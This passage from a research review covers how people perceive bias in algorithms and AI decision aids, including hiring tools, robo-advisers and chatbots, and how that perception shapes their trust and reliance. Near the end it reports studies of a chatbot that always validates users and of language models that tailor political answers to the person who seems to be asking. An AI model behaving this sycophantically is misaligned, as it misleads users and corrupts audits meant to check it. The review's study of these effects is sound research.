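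Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that this expectation made people more willing to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against potentially discriminatory outcomes. For example, if a supposedly neutral machine turns down most of the women who apply for a job, an onlooker may conclude that the women were weaker candidates.

People can still see machines as less biased than humans after learning that a machine has discriminated. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), 230 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources specialist rated applicants from one to five stars and systematically gave women fewer. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about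 the algorithm or specialist on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average agreement that the decider... | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| was motivated by prejudice | 54 | 72 |
| was objective | 51 | 25 |

Most participants recognised that the algorithm treated women worse, and the 9-point gap on that question was the smallest of the three. The gap was larger on the question of motive. Participants also rated the algorithm twice as objective as the specialist, although both had done the same thing. "Less biased" can therefore mean that a machine treats people more equally or that it bears them no ill will, and the evidence here is stronger for the second meaning.

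Other studies have not found that people see machines as less biased. In *Artificial fairness?* (2021), an experiment with policing vignettes, participants saw about as much bias in decisions attributed to an algorithm as in those attributed to a person, although the comparison varied with the scenario. The outcome mattered more than the decision-maker, and participants saw less bias in decisions that turned out well, whether a person or an algorithm had made them.

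Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, reported the reverse. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Yochanan Bigman worked on both this project and the one about the technology company, so the conflicting results don't come from opposing groups of researchers. The wording of the vignettes may matter, since it can lead people to infer different motives for an algorithm that taught itself than for one that a company wrote.

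Polls suggest that people can expect machines to be more even-handed than humans and still worry that machines are biased. In a survey of about 11,000 American adults that the Pew Research Center published in 2023, 47% thought AI would be better than humans at treating all job applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. In a Pew report from April 2025, 55% of American adults said they were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. The two results are compatible because the 2025 question was not about how AI compares with people.

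### The perfect automation schema

Believing that machines are neutral might make their bias more damaging to trust when it is discovered. Research on automation describes a similar effect for ordinary errors. The perfect automation schema, an idea associated with work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in the early 2000s, is the belief that automation should be nearly perfect. A machine's mistake contradicts this belief, so it reduces trust more than a mistake by a human adviser, which people expect from time to time. By the same logic, a recruiter who expected an aid to be neutral should lose more trust over an unfair score from the aid than over the same score from a colleague.

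Later studies have not always found this pattern. In three experiments from 2022, about 820 people decided on loans, examined simulated X-rays or estimated the reactivity of chemicals in containers. Each received advice attributed to a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision support system, and half saw the adviser make one obvious error. The error generally lowered trust, but no more in the machines than in the human. Participants trusted the human more than the machines whether or not there had been an error. In the X-ray task, the human's average trust rating was 83 out of 100 and the AI's was 66.

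The difference may be because the human adviser in these experiments was an expert, whereas earlier studies had often used a less qualified person. People may expect a machine to outperform a novice without expecting it to outperform a radiologist. The errors were also simple misjudgements that did not involve unfair treatment of a group.

### Why people see more bias in an algorithm than in themselves

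A recruiter deciding whether to use an aid often has no expert to compare it with, only their own judgement. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) examined this comparison in nine experiments, reported in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*. The experiments had more than 6,000 participants in total, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*

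In the first experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to rent various Airbnb listings. Each listing showed an average star rating and an invented host's name, which was distinctively African American or white. The researchers then explained how a host's race can bias such ratings, showed each participant a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was, from 1 to 7, that bias had influenced those ratings.

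Each participant saw one of four things: their own ratings, correctly labelled; their own ratings, falsely attributed to an algorithm; their own ratings, falsely attributed to another person; or the output of a real algorithm based on their preferences.

Participants saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in ratings they knew to be their own, even when the ratings were identical and had been falsely labeled as an algorithm's. This design makes the finding convincing because a real algorithm might exaggerate the bias in the data it learned from, and people would then be right to see more bias in its output.

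The researchers found the same pattern for age, gender and attractiveness, using photographs of drivers for a ride-hailing service. Morewedge (2024), in *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, adds that the pattern persisted when people had a reason to report what they saw: a cash bonus for matching the judgement of bias made by another participant who saw the same decisions. It also held among participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group, such as women judging gender bias.

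Celiktutan and colleagues attribute much of this to the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Emily Pronin and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2002. As *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* recounts, participants read short descriptions of various biases and rated how susceptible they were, or how susceptible someone else was, such as a classmate or the average American. Participants rated themselves less susceptible, and another team replicated the results in preregistered experiments in 2021. Pronin and Hazel (2023), in *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, report that the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures, and affects professional settings including medicine, law and human resources.

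The usual explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. A recruiter whose shortlist includes nobody over fifty can remember weighing experience and qualifications, but not age. That feels like proof of fairness, even though bias can be unconscious. Someone else doesn't have the recruiter's memories and sees only that nobody on the shortlist is over fifty. People judging an algorithm also see only its decisions.

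Two findings support this account. The participants most prone to the blind spot were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves. Participants also saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in those of algorithms. They judged algorithms and other people by the same standard and themselves more leniently, so the experiments do not show that people consider machines more biased than humans in general.

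Self-protection also seems to play a part. Participants thought race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but they saw no such difference for star ratings, which are a respectable reason to choose a listing. Morewedge told Advanced Science News in *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024) that people see more of an influence in algorithms than in themselves when it threatens their view of themselves.

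In the final experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had assessed. They were more likely to do so when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result. A difference in perceived bias therefore led to a difference in behaviour, which is unusual in this research. But the researchers had told participants which bias to look for, so the experiment does not show that people would have noticed it unprompted.

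The result implies that a recruiter whose aid has learned from the recruiter's own past decisions may spot the bias in the scores and correct it. But a recruiter who instead discards the scores and relies on personal judgement will bring back the same bias in a form that is harder to see.

Most people seem to regard algorithms as more opaque than other people, although Morewedge likens the two because the thinking of both is hidden. In *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022), participants rated how well they understood the way a recruiter or an algorithm evaluates video interviews, and the average was 5.9 out of 7 for the recruiter and 4.2 for the algorithm. Among participants who first had to explain the process in detail, the averages were only 3.7 and 2.9, which means that much of the apparent understanding of the recruiter was an illusion.

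Celiktutan and colleagues found that people judged others about as severely as they judged algorithms. Earlier findings might suggest more leniency towards a human recruiter's bias. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people partly fill in what they do not know about another person's reasoning with their own, so they might also project their own good intentions onto the recruiter. But the participants in Celiktutan and colleagues' research had just read about a specific bias and had a set of ratings in front of them, which may have left less room for projection.

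### Outrage at discrimination by machines

Bigman and colleagues predicted that people would react less angrily to discrimination by a machine than by a human. They reasoned that anger at a wrong depends on the motive behind it, and that people doubt an algorithm can dislike women. However, people might react more angrily to the machine because one algorithm can treat thousands of applicants unfairly. The perfect automation schema also suggests a harsher reaction.

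They tested this with the story about the technology company. Among 770 participants, average outrage at the discrimination was 61 out of 100 when an algorithm was responsible and 73 when the human specialist was. In the statistical analysis, the difference in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole gap. The first 240 people recruited did not show a significant difference (p = 0.098), so the researchers registered a plan to enlarge the sample before recruiting more.

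Five further studies of discrimination by race, age or gender all found less outrage at algorithms than at humans. The difference ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the largest came from a sample of 122. The modest British figure is probably the better guide.

Ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain the gap. Bigman and colleagues also surveyed 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, whose average outrage was 6.2 out of 7 when an algorithm discriminated and 6.6 when a person did, so they objected strongly to both. The difference appeared among employees with average self-rated knowledge of AI, but not among those who rated their knowledge well below the group's average.

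A company cannot count on an algorithm to protect it from blame. In another of the studies, 458 participants rated their outrage at a company's hiring practices before and after learning that its screening disadvantaged women. Beforehand, they were angrier if the company screened applicants with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than if a human did the screening (11). Learning of the discrimination increased outrage less when an algorithm had done the screening, but the final ratings of 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human did not differ significantly.

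Participants were somewhat more lenient toward the company when they compared two employers side by side. They judged a discriminating employer slightly less negatively if it had used an algorithm (54 versus 60). They also gave an employer less credit for hiring unusually many women if an algorithm was the reason (42 versus 51). In a separate study, participants were less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

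Most of these participants judged harm to strangers, but *For Me or Against Me?* (2024) studied people who received the decision themselves. It reports that they thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when it came from AI than when it came from a human, and so reacted less negatively. The decisions were not necessarily discriminatory, so the result is more about how people react to disappointment than how they perceive bias.

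People who are less outraged by an algorithm's bias may not trust it more, because they can see no malice in it and still think it incompetent and refuse to use it. According to the theories of trust discussed earlier, though, a fault that looks like incompetence should damage trust less widely than one that looks like unfairness. If people rarely attribute prejudice to machines, a recruiter might respond to a biased aid by doubting only its scores for the affected group. The vignettes do not test this, because participants had no further scores to follow or reject.

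### The objection that machines ignore individual circumstances

People can see a process as unfair even when it is free of prejudice. David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon reported in 2020 that people considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them, because they thought it reduced people to numbers and left out context. For example, a human recruiter might take into account that an applicant spent two years out of work caring for a parent, while people expect an algorithm to register only a gap. In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge described a similar worry in medicine, that a machine will overlook what is distinctive about a patient. They called this concern uniqueness neglect.

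This objection and the expectation of neutrality both come from the belief that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone. People who believe this can conclude that the algorithm is unlikely to discriminate and also that it will treat their own case badly. A finding that people see machines as less biased therefore does not imply that they want machines to decide.

Bigman and colleagues did not reproduce the difference in perceived fairness. After learning that the company's hiring process discriminated against women, their participants rated its fairness at 18 out of 100 with an algorithm and 20 with a human. By then, neither version looked fair to them.

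Some studies cannot separate the two kinds of unfairness because they combine them in one score. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) asked 1,822 people to imagine that a human or an algorithmic judge would settle their divorce. Its measure of trust averaged ratings of how trustworthy, unbiased, fair and predictable the judge seemed. *Consumers in the Age of AI*, a dissertation that includes these experiments, reports that people trusted the algorithmic judge less and were less inclined to go to court. A participant who considered the algorithm less biased but also less trustworthy would get a middling score that hid both opinions.

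People may also knowingly accept some bias in exchange for human judgement. In a dissertation on consumers, Demirdag found that the emotional side of human decisions adds more to people's satisfaction than human bias takes away. This tolerance was limited in tasks such as handling data, where emotion contributes little.

### Whether people who expect prejudice prefer machines

If people think of machines as impartial, those who fear human prejudice have the most to gain from them. Jago and Laurin found that people were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might face discrimination. *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports that the threat of unequal treatment also made algorithms more attractive in medicine, where people are usually averse to them.

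The preference also depends on whether people imagine making the decision or being the subject of it. In the 2022 experiments with loans, X-rays and chemicals, participants trusted a human adviser more than a machine. But when asked who should assess them for a loan, they were more willing to accept an AI (average rating 3.7) or a decision support system (3.9) than a human (2.8). A desire for impartial treatment may explain the reversal, though the researchers did not test this. The reversal suggests that job applicants might welcome a hiring aid that the recruiter distrusts.

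Such a preference may rest on a misunderstanding. Lima and colleagues (2025) point out that people need to know that algorithms learn from past human decisions to recognise how they can perpetuate injustice, and that most people's understanding of algorithms is far from accurate. An applicant who hopes to escape prejudiced recruiters may not realise that the decision aid learned from those recruiters' choices.

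People who belong to groups that face discrimination do not necessarily favour machines. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a 2018 Pew survey of 4,594 American adults in which 45% of Black respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25% of white respondents. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 61% and 49%. These answers do not show whether Black respondents would have preferred a loan officer or a judge, because someone can consider an algorithm unfair and still expect people to be less fair.

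Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied how racial minorities, women and older adults respond to companies whose algorithms disadvantage their group. In an analysis of existing data and four experiments, people responded more negatively when the algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would. Participants saw it that way when it had learned from unrepresentative data or used a feature such as a postcode as a proxy for race, but not when it used statistical information about a group. People in these groups may therefore prefer a machine while it seems impartial but turn against it if it seems to share human prejudices.

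In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (2024), 2,197 people rated examples of image search results, some of which earlier research had identified as biased. Participants from marginalised gender or sexual-orientation groups were more likely to rate the examples as severely harmful, but those from marginalised racial groups were not. Personal experience of discrimination and having friends or family in marginalised groups also affected the ratings.

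Another version of the claim is that people turn to AI because they distrust other people, whatever the reason for that distrust. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this deferred trust. They gave 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students 30 questions, such as how to find out what year the light bulb was invented or what to do about wanting revenge. For each question, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide.

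Students chose adults most often (35%), followed by AI (28%). They chose AI mostly for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

This is weak evidence that perceived human bias leads people to choose machines. The predictors were general ratings of trust, so a student might have distrusted priests because they seemed uninformed about light bulbs rather than biased. With only 55 students, models that predict each choice from many personal characteristics can pick up chance patterns. Choosing a guide for a hypothetical question also doesn't show that the students would follow its advice.

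Wang and Dietvorst (2023), in *Neither Biased Algorithms nor Biased Humans are Desirable*, came closer to studying the use of a decision aid. They described a human decision-maker and an AI as each either biased or unbiased, and asked participants whether the human should consult the AI. In studies about doctors (806 participants) and judges (804), people favoured consultation less when the AI was described as biased and more when the human was. The two effects were additive. On a scale from 1 (strongly for consultation) to 6 (strongly against), the average for an unbiased judge and an unbiased AI was 4.1. It fell to 2.7 when only the judge was biased, and was 3.3 when both were, slightly in favour of consulting the biased AI.

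In a third study, 801 people decided whether an essay grader should consult an AI, in a task with a prize at stake.

| Share choosing consultation | Unbiased grader | Biased grader |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased AI | 55% | 73% |
| Biased AI | 44% | 49% |

Participants were less likely to support consulting the AI when it was described as biased, but 44% still wanted an unbiased grader to use it. When both the grader and the AI were described as biased, participants split almost evenly on whether the grader should use it. This split is reasonable because the description did not say whether the AI shared the grader's bias or had the opposite one, and an opposite bias could make the final grade fairer. Participants were choosing for someone else, and the study did not measure how closely a grader who consulted the AI would follow its advice.

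## Experiments that tell people an aid is biased

Wang and Dietvorst had people choose for someone else. Other researchers have told people that an aid is biased, then asked whether they would use it themselves or watched them use it. The researchers randomly choose whom to tell about the bias, so any later difference in trust or reliance between the groups comes either from being told or from chance.

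However, these experiments tell participants that the aid is biased, so they show how people act on that belief but not whether people would have formed it on their own.

### A robo-adviser that earned more for men

For *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021), Draws, Szlávik and colleagues asked 489 people in June 2019 to imagine that their bank offered a robo-adviser, a program that suggests savings plans and investments. Participants saw only a description of the fictional adviser and a table of results.

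The first table showed that the balances of customers who used the adviser grew by an average of 20% a year, compared with 10% for everyone else. Participants rated whether the adviser "can be trusted to make correct recommendations" and whether they would benefit from it, and said whether they would use it. A second table split the results by gender, and participants answered the same questions again. The average for all users stayed at 20%, but the split depended on the condition.

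| Condition | Growth for men using the adviser | Growth for women using the adviser | Participants | Changed from yes to no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 20% | 124 | 1 |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 121 | 9 |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | 121 | 23 |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 122 | 16 |

Men and women without the adviser both gained 10%. Women in the strong condition therefore did no better with the adviser than without it, and women in the extreme condition did worse.

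Trust tended to fall further as the gap widened, but the loss differed significantly from the control group's only in the extreme condition. The experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of trust in the milder conditions, because it had about 120 people in each group and used a strict threshold for significance.

Draws and colleagues detected no difference between men and women in how much trust they lost (p = 0.096), although they had expected one because the bias favoured men. When they compared statistical models of the data, the model with equal losses did nearly four times as well as the one with different losses, which is moderate evidence that the losses were similar. The men did see that the bias did not harm them, and their ratings of personal benefit held steady while the women's fell.

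Mayer and colleagues' account of trust would explain why the men lost trust if the bias violated their principles. Draws and colleagues suggest that some men may have been thinking of women they cared about. The wording could also have contributed. The question was whether the adviser could be trusted "in general", so a man could lower his rating on women's behalf and still expect good advice for himself.

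Participants' answers about using the adviser differed significantly across the four conditions but did not closely follow the trust ratings. More people changed from yes to no in the strong condition (23) than in the extreme one (16), although this difference could easily be chance. In the extreme condition, 105 of the 122 participants gave the same answer both times, including any who answered no twice.

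Draws and colleagues do not report these changes separately for men and women, which makes them hard to interpret. A woman who refused the extreme adviser would be choosing 10% growth over 5%, while a man who refused it would be giving up 25 percentage points of growth, presumably on principle. Participants had no actual adviser to use, so the experiment measured their stated trust and willingness, and refusing cost them no money.

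*GLEaN* (2026) reports a similar effect on attitudes in an experiment with a different kind of system, a program that generates images from text. After people saw evidence that the program was biased, their belief that AI treats groups equally shifted most, and their trust in AI's outputs had the next largest shift. This fits Lee and See's sequence from belief to attitude.

### A drilling aid that ignored costs

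Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, recorded how people used an aid. Their 435 participants played an online game in which they drilled for oil on maps of 1,024 cells. They had 25 clicks per map, and each click revealed how much oil a cell held. Drilling in forest carried an environmental cost, drilling in desert did not, and players could see which cells were which.

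The aid suggested where to drill next. It used a real machine-learning model trained on a few test drills, and the researchers added random noise to make less accurate versions. For some players, the suggestions were based only on the oil and left out the cost of drilling in forest, which was either 20% or 40% of the largest possible yield. The researchers told these players that the aid left out this cost.

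Solans and colleagues measured reliance as the distance between the cell the aid suggested and the one the player chose. Players stayed closer to the suggestions of the more accurate aids. With the least accurate aid, the average distance was close to that between two random cells, so players were largely ignoring it. This difference in behaviour mostly did not show up in a survey afterwards about confidence in the aid, its reliability and similar matters, where median ratings differed by less than 5 points out of 40 between the accuracy levels.

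Solans and colleagues describe the response to bias as small and inconsistent. When forest was cheap, players scored about 75 points per click with the unbiased aid and 74 with the biased one. When forest was expensive, they scored 74 and 71. Only the smaller difference, with cheap forest, was statistically significant. In its discussion section, the paper reverses the direction of the expensive-forest result, which conflicts with its figures.

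These figures are scores, and the paper breaks down distance from the suggestions by accuracy but not by bias. The experiment therefore shows that a known bias did little damage to performance, but not whether it changed reliance. Scores might have held up because players ignored the biased aid, or because they followed it and corrected for the missing costs.

### Why the two results differ

The robo-adviser treated women worse than men, while the drilling aid left out a number. Nobody in the drilling game was a victim, so players had no moral reason to reject the aid. They also spent only about two seconds on each click, which left little time to form an opinion of the aid's designers.

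The measures also differ: participants can express disapproval by rejecting an imaginary banking app without losing anything, whereas players lose points when they ignore a useful suggestion.

Players could also correct the drilling aid's error. Suppose it suggests a forest cell with a yield of 80 and a cost of 40, for a net score of 40. Neighbouring cells hold similar amounts of oil, so a player who clicks on the desert cell next door might get a yield of 75 at no cost, for a net score of 75. The player would then be using almost all of the aid's information while correcting for its bias, as a recruiter can by adding back the ten points taken off older applicants' scores.

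The bank's customers learned from the table that women earned less, but not which recommendations were worse or what to buy instead, so they could not correct for the bias. Similarly, a recruiter who hears only that an aid "is biased against older applicants" must either use the aid as it is or stop using it.

The two experiments differ in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. A better test would use one task and one measure of reliance, and separately vary whether the bias harmed a group of people and whether users could correct it.

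### Warnings about bias

Many AI products carry warnings that the system may be wrong or biased. Researchers have tested such warnings mostly on chatbots and writing tools, which often influence opinions instead of recommending decisions. As with decision aids, the question is whether believing a system is biased changes how far people follow it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that perceived bias can make a model less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic misconception, such as the belief that each immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each participant discussed the topic with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the view held by most academic economists.

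Before talking to ChatGPT, half of the participants read a warning about its training data. Republicans read that the data had a liberal skew, and Democrats read that it had a conservative one. A stronger version of the warning also described political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Everyone talked to the same model, so the warnings changed perceived bias without changing the system.

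The warnings considerably weakened ChatGPT's influence, but most of it remained. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, 28% less than with no warning. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34% of those who received no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22% of those who received the stronger warning.

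Another group read that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts, without being told which side the bias favored. According to the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), this notice made almost no difference (0.03 points). People apparently reacted to hearing that the bias was against their own side, which general disclaimers about bias don't tell them.

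Participants who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of simply dismissing what ChatGPT told them. Their resistance was not necessarily an improvement. If the economists are right, the warning made people less willing to follow good advice and gave them no reason to think ChatGPT was wrong about the topic they were discussing.

Trust in AI chatbots in general fell by 0.10 standard deviations after the stronger warning, compared with an effect of 0.22 on belief. The gap is not very surprising, because someone can become wary of ChatGPT on economics and still think chatbots are reliable on most things.

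People may respond differently when the bias is in their favour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Others saw the same warning with an added statement that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being. The rest saw either a plain notice that the chatbot was AI or no banner.

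The plain notice had no detectable effect. Both of the more specific warnings reduced trust and made the chatbot seem less objective, but neither significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. I think the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by almost as much (0.09), although only the first effect was statistically significant. The evidence is better for willingness to make amends, where the effect of the same warning was −0.01 and the likely range excludes an improvement of more than 0.09.

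If the result does hold up, one reason may be that the chatbot still made people feel understood. None of the warnings significantly changed people's ratings of how understood, validated and cared for they felt. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering them personally.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which warning people about bias also did not help. Participants wrote about social issues with a tool whose suggested wording favoured one side, and their own attitudes moved towards that side. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The warnings came either before or after they wrote. Participants were concentrating on writing, and may not have thought of the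 suggestions as advice they could accept or reject.

A warning helped more in a task where people could check the answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were wrong in a consistent direction. After 60 cases with its help, participants classified 25 on their own, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

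In the first experiment, with 175 students, some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some were told that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest were told nothing about its accuracy. Both figures describe the same accuracy, but people who read about the errors followed fewer wrong recommendations and picked up less of the bias. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias people acquired.

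The third experiment added a group who worked without the AI throughout. People with the AI made more mistakes than this group, even if they had read the warning. So for a task that people can do well alone, warning them about the biased aid worked less well than removing it.

A general notice about bias had no effect in the experiment on economic beliefs, but it helped in the one on tissue samples. This may be because participants looking at an image could act on the warning by counting cells, while chatbot users have no similar way to check an argument about trade or a judgement about a quarrel with a friend. This explanation is a guess, since the experiments also differed in many other ways.

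A disclaimer can even raise trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study with 52 people, some participants took a disclaimer on AI-generated content as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits. The sample is too small to show how common this reaction is.

### Perceived political slant

People also judge a chatbot's politics from what it writes. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model had written each answer. Across about 180,000 ratings, both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to favour Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people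 saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions.

Republicans and Democrats both saw a slant to the left. If only Republicans had seen it, their own politics could have explained it. The researchers also found that instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and made users more satisfied. Perceived slant therefore depends at least partly on the text of the answers.

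However, real users may not all see the same text. Researchers usually test a model's politics with a fixed questionnaire, and leading models tend to come out on the left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) shows that they do so partly because models adapt their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. A Republican and a Democrat who disagree about a chatbot's slant could therefore both be right about the answers they received.

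People can also come to believe that an aid is biased because other people say it is. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. They might have noticed a slant in its answers or heard politicians call AI "woke". The warnings raised this perception in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer significant, so a few paragraphs of text were enough to create much of the perception.

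### When distrust comes before perceived bias

So far we have treated perceived bias as a cause of lower trust, but people who already distrust an aid may also be quicker to call it biased. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from two experiments run in 2023.

Participants read a false claim that falling gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest level in 50 years. An automated fact-checker, which the researchers had invented, then corrected the claim by stating that gun ownership had not changed. Participants rated the fact-checker on eight statements about bias, such as whether its designers' beliefs had unduly influenced it, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

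In the larger experiment, 1,072 people read that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate. Those who read the lower figure rated it as more biased, by about 0.3 points. People seem to have treated general inaccuracy as a sign of bias, although accuracy doesn't measure bias. A fact-checker that is 67% accurate could make its mistakes evenly in both directions, and one that is 97% accurate could make all of them against the same side.

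Prior trust in AI had a similar relationship with perceived bias. Before seeing the claim or the correction, participants rated how trustworthy AI is, how much it benefits society and how useful it is for checking facts. People who scored one point lower on this seven-point measure later gave the fact-checker a bias score about 0.27 points higher. A smaller experiment with 302 people, who received no information about accuracy, found almost the same relationship (0.25 points).

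The researchers assigned the accuracy figures at random, so the figures must have caused the difference in perceived bias. The evidence on prior trust is weaker because the researchers only measured it. Some other trait, such as a general suspicion of technology companies, might explain both the low trust and the high bias scores. But participants had not yet heard of this fact-checker when their trust was measured, so its perceived bias cannot have caused their distrust.

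The smaller experiment also shows that perceived bias may matter little for what people go on to believe. Trust in AI predicted how biased the fact-checker seemed, but not whether people still accepted the false claim after the correction. Their existing views on gun control were a much better predictor of whether they accepted it.

People may also call advice biased because they disagree with it. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) asked 57 master's students in computer science to judge how likely attackers were to exploit software flaws. The students read eight reports based on real ones from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each came with a recommendation to rate the risk as medium or high, supposedly from either an analyst with over 15 years of experience or a machine-learning algorithm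 "with high accuracy scores".

For half the reports, the researchers switched the recommendation so that it contradicted the centre's own assessment. They counted a student as disagreeing if the student did not accept the recommended rating. They measured perceived bias with four items on a five-point scale, including "The overall final recommendation looks biased".

The students' odds of disagreeing with a recommendation were almost twice as high when it was attributed to the algorithm rather than the analyst, but they saw the two as about equally biased. They also did not see switched recommendations as noticeably more biased than the originals. Only disagreement predicted perceived bias. Bias scores were about 0.6 points higher when students disagreed with the recommendation, whichever source it was attributed to.

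The algorithm provoked more disagreement but no more perceived bias, and these two results are compatible. If the algorithm's label raised disagreement by 15 percentage points, and each disagreement added 0.6 points to the bias score, the average score would rise by only 0.09 points, too small an increase to detect reliably with 57 students.

The direction of cause is unclear. Students saw the recommendation before they decided, so some may have rejected it because it looked biased, while others may have called it biased because they had rejected it. The bias items were also about single recommendations, but a systematic error shows up only across many. The students had a few hours of training, so professional analysts might respond differently.

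Together, the experiments suggest that perceived bias and distrust can each increase the other. A recruiter who dislikes automated scoring may take the first odd score as proof of unfairness, and then trust the aid even less. If a survey finds more distrust among users who think an aid is biased, researchers cannot tell from it how much of the distrust came from the perceived bias, rather than the reverse. They would need to measure trust before people learn anything about the aid's fairness, or randomly vary perceived bias or trust, as Draws and colleagues did with the tables of returns.

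A complaint of bias may therefore mean that an aid treats a group unfairly, that it makes too many mistakes of any kind, or that the user disagreed with it. Each problem needs a different remedy. If the maker of a hiring aid responds by advertising 97% accuracy, recruiters may start to see the aid as less biased even though it still deducts ten points from every applicant over fifty.

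## Experiments in which people work with a biased aid

Outside an experiment, nobody is likely to tell a recruiter that the aid takes ten points off older applicants. To resist the bias on purpose, the recruiter must notice it, lose some trust in the aid, and decide differently about the affected applicants. Any of these steps can fail. For example, the recruiter may notice that older applicants score low but assume they are weaker candidates.

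People can also correct some of an aid's bias without noticing it. A recruiter who reads an older applicant's file carefully may raise the aid's score from 50 to 60 because the applicant seems better than that, and never connect the low score with age. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to give people a biased aid without telling them about the bias, then record what they notice, what they think of the aid and what they decide. Most experiments record only one or two of these.

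### How many people notice

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, came close to recording all three. They asked 260 German-speaking adults, most with no experience in human resources, to try out a hiring algorithm. The researchers simulated the algorithm and wrote its scores.

Participants considered applicants for two jobs, an AI manager and a software developer. For each job they saw eight men, each with a photo, name, age, degrees, previous positions and a score from 0 to 100 for his fit with the job. They could change any score with a slider. The program then showed two finalists, whom the researchers had also chosen in advance, and participants said whether they were satisfied with the selection.

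Two of the eight men had Turkish names, and each had an equally qualified counterpart with a German name. For half of the participants, the aid gave both men in each pair nearly the same score. For the other half, it scored the man with the Turkish name 10% lower and never chose him as a finalist.

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether the algorithm had been biased in favour of German applicants. Of the 130 people who had used the biased aid, 54 said yes, as did 15 of the 130 who had used the unbiased one.

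Those 15 people show that some participants will report a bias whether or not there is one. If the same proportion of the first group (12%) would have said yes regardless, only about a third of the rest of that group detected the bias.

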